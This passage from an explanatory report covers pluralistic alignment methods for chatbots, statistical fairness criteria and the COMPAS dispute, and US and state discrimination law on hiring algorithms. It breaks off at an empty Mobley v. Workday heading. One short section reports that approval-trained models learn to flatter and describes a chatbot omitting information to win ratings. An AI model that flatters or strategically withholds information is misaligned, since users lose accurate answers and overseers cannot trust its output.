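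In a simpler experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The usual method produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Satisfying both groups was easy here because neither minded what the other wanted. The Pell Grant example is harder because one answer can't both include and leave out the grants.

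Max-min can lower the average benefit when groups' interests conflict. If each group gets nothing from the answer it likes less, giving A five times in six leaves the groups equal at 0.83 units, while always giving B would raise the average to 1.5. Max-min also requires the groups' scores to share a zero point, which comparisons can't establish because they reveal only differences. A developer who shifts one group's scores up or down can therefore change which group counts as worst off. *APPA* (2026) argues that training only on the worst-off group's rewards ignores everyone else's and may stall once that group improves. It proposes giving every group some weight and underserved groups more.

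### Giving each person a different model

A chatbot can give different people different answers. In the Pell Grant example, giving each student the answer they prefer would produce an average utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 units, more than any single answer would give. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making the service worse for anyone else.

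*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for training one model that adapts its answers to the groups a person belongs to. Treating every combination of groups separately would quickly become unmanageable, since ten overlapping groups can produce over 1,000 combinations. The method guarantees every group the limit on distortion that NLHF achieves only for the population as a whole. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The guarantee improves when members of a group want similar things. If group membership doesn't predict what people want, knowing it can't improve on the general limit.

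Personalisation requires information that people may not want to share, such as whether they are poor. Gârbacea accepts that a system could also infer people's politics or health from their ordinary preferences, use what it knows to manipulate them, or shield them from views they dislike. She would let style, tone and level of detail vary freely, require safeguards for topics that involve values, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

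Models also don't always adapt as instructed. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to express particular values at particular strengths and found that some values and directions were easier to produce than others. When they asked for several values at once, a strongly requested value tended to dominate.

A more basic limit is that personalisation only works if one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Two patients can't both be first in line for the same liver, and a platform can't remove a threatening post only for the people it offends.

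### Several views in one answer

Some questions have more than one good answer. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, a chatbot could say 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A good reply can explain both. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers reasonable. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) distinguishes it from steerable pluralism, where a model adopts a chosen perspective, and distributional pluralism, where the mix of a model's answers matches the mix of views in a population.

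Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, and a system that kept only the most popular answer would have discarded the rest.

That figure is weaker evidence of competing cultural views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The participants' written explanations are more informative, because some give coherent local or practical reasons for accepting an answer that would have been discarded.

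An answer that covers several views takes longer to read and may give a false claim the same standing as a true one. This approach also fails when a system must choose one action, such as keeping or removing a post on a platform.

### Principles chosen by the public

People can also vote on general principles instead of individual answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a language model to follow it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let the public write the list. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 remained.

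To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted voters into two groups by their voting patterns. They then multiplied together the probabilities that a member of each group would agree with a principle:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

A principle needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, the score that 85% agreement in each group would give. A principle with 95% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller would score only 0.285 and be excluded, even if most voters supported it.

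Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic uses for its Claude models, keeping everything else the same. They tested both on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social characteristics tested. The improvement was larger for disability, perhaps because the public had asked for answers accessible to disabled people.

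The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public's model matched the opinions of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. With only one model for each constitution, the experiment can't show whether another public's principles would also reduce bias.

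*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right, because the scoring formula gives the smaller of the two groups something close to a veto. But the software formed those groups from votes, so a minority too small or scattered to form its own group gets no such protection. The researchers also lacked data on race, so they couldn't check whether the sample was racially representative. The constitution doesn't say what to do when two principles conflict, so the model has to resolve the conflict itself.

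### Norms that don't come from preferences

Kazeev and Phan reject the idea that a model should follow people's combined preferences at all. One reason they give is that people tend to reward agreement more than correction, so models trained on approval learn to flatter. They propose that a model instead aim to solve the user's actual problem, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that popularity cannot override. Pluralism would still apply to style and to the many trade-offs within these limits.

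This approach could protect a minority whose needs most people overlook. Kazeev and Phan count an answer as dishonest if it strategically omits information to win approval. A chatbot that left out Pell Grants because most users rate answers without them more highly would arguably break that rule, regardless of how people voted.

Somebody still has to choose and interpret the norms. Kazeev and Phan discuss the objections that their limits lack democratic legitimacy and reflect a particular culture. Lawfulness is an especially awkward limit because some governments require models to endorse claims that may be false. Kazeev and Phan say a developer must then either obey or leave the market. The limits also can't settle a dispute over two answers that are both accurate, honest and lawful.

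### What released models use

Released chatbots combine several of these approaches. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe GPT-4 and Claude as products of RLHF with a learned reward model, and Claude's training has also used Anthropic's constitution. According to Kazeev and Phan, developers train almost all leading systems for broadly accepted qualities such as accuracy and honesty, even where users would reward something else. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots can also be personalised through custom instructions and memory of past conversations, but these features don't guarantee any group a minimum quality of service. The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF and the group-based method comes from research experiments.

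Public input has also influenced released models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants, and found that they largely agreed. It made some changes where they didn't. These changes can affect the models because, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document is a shared framework for training and evaluation. The public's role was advisory, and OpenAI decided which changes to adopt.

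## Choosing a fairness criterion when the criteria conflict

After settling a system's goal, data and labels, a builder still has to decide what treating groups equally means. The usual tool is a fairness criterion, a statistical condition the system must meet across groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven that researchers have proposed, and a system can rarely meet all of them. Different criteria protect different people, so choosing one means settling another value conflict.

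### Five criteria and who would want them

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime.

- **Equal selection rates** mean that the software flags the same share of each group. The idea is that groups should share benefits and burdens in proportion to their numbers. It appeals to people who think past discrimination caused the differences between groups, or who distrust the records of outcomes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. If base rates differ, even a perfect predictor fails this test.
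- **Equal false positive and false negative rates** mean that people who behave alike face the same chance of an error, whatever their group. A defendant who will never reoffend would want equal false positive rates, because she has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of a wrongful flag than anyone else.
- **Equal false discovery rates** mean that a flag is equally likely to be wrong in every group. Officials who act on flags want this, and so do people who fear that officials will take a flag less seriously, or more seriously, because of the person's group. Researchers usually call it predictive parity.
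- **Calibration** means that a given score implies the same probability of reoffending in every group. A judge who reads the scores needs this. If a score of 7 meant a 50% risk for men and 30% for women, the judge would have a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently.
- **Treating similar individuals alike** protects each person rather than the average member of a group. It appeals to anyone who has lost out to a comparable candidate. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a version in which somebody first specifies how similar any two people are for the task at hand. That is where people disagree. A bank may regard two applicants with equal incomes as similar, while a critic may reply that one of them earned that income despite discrimination.

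Calibration doesn't guarantee equal false discovery rates. If the software flags everyone whose risk exceeds 50%, and most flagged people have a 90% risk in one group but a 60% risk in the other, flags will be wrong more often in the second group.

### Why equally reliable flags produce unequal errors

The university's dropout flags were equally reliable in both groups, yet the false positive rates were unequal. A short calculation explains why. It uses four quantities for each group:

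- p is the base rate, here of reoffending.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of future reoffenders whom the software flags. It equals 1 minus the false negative rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right. It equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, N × p will reoffend, and the software correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who won't reoffend gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

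FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second will reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
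| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The identity gives the same false positive rates of 1 × ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and ¼ × ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although flags are equally reliable in both groups.

Chouldechova describes three ways to trade off the criteria. The court can accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. It can keep flags equally reliable and lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, but the identity implies that the software would catch only 15% of group A's reoffenders. Or it can equalise both error rates and let the reliability of flags differ between groups.

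The last option can make one group worse off without helping the other. If nobody can improve the predictions for group A, the court could equalize the false positive rates by raising group B's to 40%. The software would wrongly flag 320 people in group B instead of 80. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which a rule meant to increase fairness leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

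### What the impossibility theorems prove

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

1. Within each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome. This is calibration.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
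3. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three fairness conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% risk have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't have it also receive the same average score in each group. The paper proves that scores can meet all three conditions only if the outcome is equally common in each group or the available information predicts every outcome with certainty.

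For the core of the proof, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Conditions 2 and 3 require x and y to each have the same value in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives x = 1 − y for one group and x = ¼(1 − y) for the other. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

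When groups have equal base rates, a system can meet all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same score, but it may still fail to.

Chouldechova proved a similar result for flags. If base rates differ and flags are equally reliable in both groups, the false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be equal. Equal base rates and perfect prediction are again exceptions. The identity shows that something less than perfect prediction is enough here: if the software never flags anyone wrongly, both false positive rates are zero, even if it misses some reoffenders. (A useless system that never flags anyone correctly also escapes the conflict.)

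The theorems allow software to improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. Suppose better data let it catch 80% of reoffenders in both groups, with 80% of flags correct in each. False positive rates would fall from 40% to 20% in group A and from 10% to 5% in group B. Flags would still be equally reliable for both groups, both groups would face fewer errors, and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 30 points to 15. But a person in group A who would not reoffend would still be four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B, because that ratio depends only on the base rates.

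Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A builder may still compromise by accepting a modest gap on one criterion to close a large gap on another.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested it on people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014 (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its counts give the following results.

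| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the flags were about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were well calibrated. Both sides had correct statistics but disagreed about which ones showed whether the tool was fair.

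The theorem accounts for only part of the gap in error rates, so Northpointe's defenders could call some of the gap unavoidable, but not all of it. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags had been equally reliable, the difference in base rates would have made the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

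Previous convictions don't fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. COMPAS does not ask about race, so the remaining difference must come from other information, such as answers about employment, housing or friends' criminal behaviour.

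According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error made flags look more reliable than they were but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

More basically, both sides counted arrests, which are an imperfect proxy for crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch two thirds of reoffenders in one group but one third in another, a score that correctly predicts a 20% risk of arrest in both groups is badly miscalibrated for crime, because the risk of reoffending is 30% in the first group and 60% in the second.

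### Are unequal error rates unfair?

One side of the philosophical dispute holds that error rates are misleading. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that legal and economic ideas of fairness usually concern people at the margin, where a slightly higher or lower risk would change the decision. The problem of infra-marginality is that error rates also depend on people far from the margin, for whom the decision was never in doubt.

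An invented example shows how it works. Every defendant has a risk of either 60% or 20%, and the court flags everyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (all flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 20% risk (none flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The court treats equally risky people the same way, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the court would have to flag 200 more people with a 20% risk, of whom 160 would not have reoffended. To lower group A's rate to 11%, it would have to release 333 people in group A with a 60% risk while detaining people in group B with the same risk.

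Hedden makes a similar argument with coins. Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and software predicts heads if that chance is above 50%. No method could predict better, and who holds the coin is irrelevant to the prediction. In the example, people enter two rooms at random. Room A ends up with 12 coins that have a 75% chance of heads and 8 that have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 coins at 60% and 10 at 40%. The expected number of heads is 10 out of 20 in each room, so the base rates are equal. Even so, the expected false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the expected false negative rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. Hedden concludes that, of the eleven criteria, only calibration might be necessary for fairness.

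These examples show that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. They don't show that COMPAS was fair, because both assume that somebody knows each person's true risk. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, which is that predictions about people are morally different because they usually rely on data about other, similar people. A defendant's score depends on how people with similar records behaved and how the police treated them, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin.

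Calibration is also too weak to guarantee fairness. Software that gave every member of one group a score of 50% and every member of another 20% would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' base rates. A court that detained everyone above 40% would detain everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes that calibration is even necessary for fairness. It argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and that algorithms should be judged the same way.

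On the other side, Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates matter morally. The reliability of a flag affects what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. She pays particular attention to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half of it for white defendants. When COMPAS erred, it therefore tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants.

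Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool adds to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. This view is more defensible, because the ratio also differs in the example with 60% and 20% risks, where the court uses one standard for everybody. Her preferred remedy is greater accuracy. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and software that uses a defendant's race could take this into account, if the law allows it.

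A third view is that the right criterion depends on the harm each error does. Chouldechova shows how to calculate this harm for a simple sentencing rule. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, then among people who won't reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups differ by 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. With the COMPAS figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Among those who would reoffend, the difference would be 2.4 months. If a flag led to job training instead, the same errors would favour Black defendants.

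Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. This is a good reason to examine the whole decision, but the sentencing example shows that error rates can directly affect how many months people spend in prison.

### When people respond to the system

The theorems assume fixed base rates, but people may change their behaviour if they know how a system will judge them. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who choose whether to comply with a rule, for example by filing an honest tax return. Suppose avoiding an audit is worth £100, and honest filers avoid one 90% of the time while dishonest filers avoid one 40% of the time. Filing honestly is then worth £100 × (0.9 − 0.4) = £50, so a person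 does it if it costs them less than £50.

An institution could use these incentives to equalise the groups' base rates, which removes the conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable decisions. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model if the institution can vary the stakes, meaning how much a favourable decision is worth. The difficulty is that the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups. They give three examples:

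- In the first, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive, and compliance costs more throughout group Y. Equal stakes can never equalise compliance. Offering a reward only to group Y raises its rate to 50%.
- In the second, the groups start from the same rates, but group X's costs vary more. A large enough reward, equal for both groups, raises compliance to 84% in each.
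- In the third, group Y starts at 84% and group X at 50%. Equal stakes can equalise the groups only by penalising compliance, which reduces it to 16% in both.

In the second case, nobody has to give up any of the criteria. The third shows that a system can look fair on every statistic and still make things worse. These are mathematical possibilities rather than evidence from a real programme, and Penn and Patty don't recommend the method for any particular use. The method also can't be used when the relevant facts are already fixed, such as a medical diagnosis or a past crime.

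### What people judge to be fair

If error rates can differ for legitimate reasons, people may not want them equalised. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this with a fictional cancer detector. They told 85 participants how accurate a model was when trained on each of two races separately, and how much training data each race had. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems. If the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, for example, the combined systems would be:

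1. 88% accurate for both races
2. 83% accurate for both races
3. 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other

When the separate models performed equally well, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the models performed differently, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over the system that averaged the two figures was statistically significant, but its lead over the system that raised both races to the higher figure was less certain.

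The cause of the gap also seemed to matter. When the race with more data also had the more accurate model, participants showed no clear preference, perhaps because the gap might only reflect a lack of data for the other race. When the race with more data had the less accurate model, participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap.

This supports the idea that people distinguish between justified and unjustified differences, but it is weak evidence about COMPAS. The experiment varied accuracy rather than base rates or the risk of a wrongful flag. Most participants had technical training, and the researchers excluded or lost 295 of the 380 people who started the survey. It is also odd to prefer 78% accuracy for one race when 88% for both is available. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point, so the result may partly reflect how the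 question presented those figures.

### Choosing from the cost of each error

Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that official AI guidelines give little help in choosing between competing kinds of unfairness. A builder can make the choice more concrete by asking what harm each error causes and who suffers it.

The costs first determine how much risk should lead to a flag. If a wrongful flag costs W and a missed case costs M, flagging someone with risk r does less expected harm than not flagging them when r × M is greater than (1 − r) × W. The threshold is therefore

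r = W / (W + M)

If missing a reoffender and wrongly flagging someone are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is a 50% chance of reoffending. Chouldechova cites estimates that, in criminal justice, a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Those ratios imply thresholds of 28% and about 6%. At 6%, a court would flag people who have a 94% chance of not reoffending. Defendants would probably choose a different ratio from victims of crime, so the builder should ask both groups.

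A dispute that seems to be about fairness between groups may actually be about this threshold. In the example with 60% and 20% risks, releasing 333 people from group A would spare 133 of them a wrongful detention and free 200 who would reoffend. That reduces total harm only if a wrongful detention is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed reoffender. But anyone who believes it is that much worse should also want to release the people in group B with a 60% risk. Someone who supports releasing only the people in group A needs another reason, such as that group A already bears too much of the burden or that biased arrest records have inflated its scores.

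The builder can then give priority to the criterion that protects whoever bears the worse error.

| What the system does | Who bears the worse error | Criterion to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to detention, investigation or refusal for those it flags | People it flags wrongly | Equal false positive rates |
| Directs help to those it flags | People who need help but whom it misses | Equal false negative rates |
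| Gives an official a score to weigh against other evidence | People whose scores the official misreads | Calibration |
| Gives an official only a flag | People whose flags the official trusts too much or too little | Equal false discovery rates |
| Shares out opportunities when past discrimination has distorted the records | The group that discrimination kept out | Equal selection rates |

The builder also has to choose a denominator for measuring wrongful flags. An honest person will care about the false positive rate, which is the fraction of honest people who are flagged, while a community may care more about the false positive share, which is the fraction of all its members who are wrongly flagged. Amsterdam chose the share for its welfare screening model. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates are 40% and 10%, while the false positive shares are 20%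 and 8%.

The builder should try to improve predictions for the group with more errors before making any group worse off to achieve equality. If a gap remains, it helps to calculate how much closing it would worsen results on the other criteria. For COMPAS, giving Black defendants the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants would mean that 70% of flags were correct for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A court that detains people because of their flags might accept that difference, provided the scores allow it and judges know about it.

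## Checking the design against discrimination law

Discrimination law may forbid a fairness criterion that suits a system's purpose, however many people want it. Since 2012, for example, insurers in the EU have had to charge men and women the same premiums, even if one sex makes more claims. Builders settle the value conflicts that the law leaves open, which vary by country, state and year.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

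In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when software deducts points from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification.

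The Supreme Court introduced the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The court held that the company could be liable even if it hadn't meant to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

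1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step compares selection rates, but the law lets an employer select groups at different rates if it has a good enough reason and no better option. The third step matters a lot for software, because a builder can often train several models on the same data. In the American healthcare case, a different target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. A plaintiff in a hiring case would need a comparable finding about the employer's own model, and usually can't get one without access to the employer's data.

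### When the remedy is itself discrimination

An employer that tries to reduce a disparate impact may commit disparate treatment. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a claim.

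The same problem limits what a builder can do to a hiring model. Setting a lower pass mark for one group (group-specific thresholds) is disparate treatment, and Title VII has expressly forbidden it for employment tests since 1991. Changing the design before anyone applies is safer, because the majority in *Ricci* said an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity.

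The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the US government legal advice, now takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Suppose two models predict job performance equally well, but one shortlists more Black applicants. On this view, an employer who picks that model for that reason discriminates against applicants of other races. Yet an employer who refuses it may lose at the third step of a disparate-impact claim. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recalls that Justice Scalia foresaw this conflict in *Ricci*. The Supreme Court has not resolved it.

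### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted a rough test for disparate impact in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The test divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A result below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 10 |
| Shortlisted | 10 | 3 |
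| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the software fails. But if it had shortlisted one more woman, the women's rate would have been 40% and the ratio exactly 0.8, which passes.

With so few applicants, the rule can't distinguish bias from luck. If the employer had drawn 13 of the 30 names at random, the result would have failed the test 44% of the time. The women's selection rate would have been below four fifths of the men's in 26% of draws, and the men's below four fifths of the women's in another 18%.

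Large samples create the opposite problem. If the software shortlists 1,000 of 2,000 men and 425 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, which passes. Yet chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times, and 75 more women would have been shortlisted at the men's rate. The guidelines allow for both problems by letting agencies consider statistical significance, so a builder should report a significance test alongside the ratio.

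The rule's result also depends on whether the builder compares pass rates or failure rates. If a screening test passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, but women fail five times as often as men.

### Federal policy since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, a law firm's summary, says the order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* adds that it pushed agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift orders the government had already won.

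The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. It found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. It then reinterpreted each step of a disparate-impact claim:

- The worker must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
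- The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The worker must produce specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

The change to the employer's burden would protect almost any model that predicts something useful. Suppose software marks down applicants with long commutes because they resign sooner, in a city where most of those applicants are Black. Reducing resignations is a valid business purpose, so the employer would easily meet its burden. The applicants would then have to find a better model themselves.

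The opinion is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding all of them.

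On 8 December 2026 the EEOC went further, voting 2-1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines had gone to the White House for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted to rescind them on 8 December too, but NPR's account of the commission's votes that week doesn't mention this. TrustList adds that disparate-impact liability remains.

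### The case for and against disparate impact

Opponents of disparate-impact liability say it causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this liability forces organisations to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to manage its numbers by race. New Haven did roughly that. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas told NPR that companies had also misused their workforce data, for example by paying managers to meet diversity targets.

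Defenders reply that a rule can exclude people unfairly without anyone intending it. Stacey Young, a former senior attorney in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, makes this argument in JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) and expects more discrimination to go unchecked if plaintiffs must always prove intent. The National Women's Law Center objects in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the opinion ignores over fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

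The worry about quotas is reasonable, but the opinion's answer to it works poorly for software. A company's model can learn that graduation dates predict who gets hired even if nobody there dislikes older applicants. If liability requires a strong inference of intent, a group that loses out this way may have no claim. "Business necessity" is also hard to read as covering practices that are merely convenient.

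Employers are unsure whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). They still have good reason to test, because applicants and states can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

### What the states have done

Several states have kept or strengthened the protection that Washington is withdrawing:

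- California has applied its employment discrimination rules expressly to automated systems since October 2025, and requires employers to keep the related records for four years.
- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, which cover automated hiring tools.
- Illinois has, since January 2026, forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.
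- Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, instead forbids developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. A hiring model that unintentionally shortlists Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants could therefore break the Illinois law but not the Texas one, although older discrimination laws may still apply in Texas.

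The rules can be unstable. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while legislators argued over rewriting it. The executive order may unsettle other states' laws too. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the order told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides them. A builder should therefore check the current law shortly before launch.

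### Mobley v. Workday

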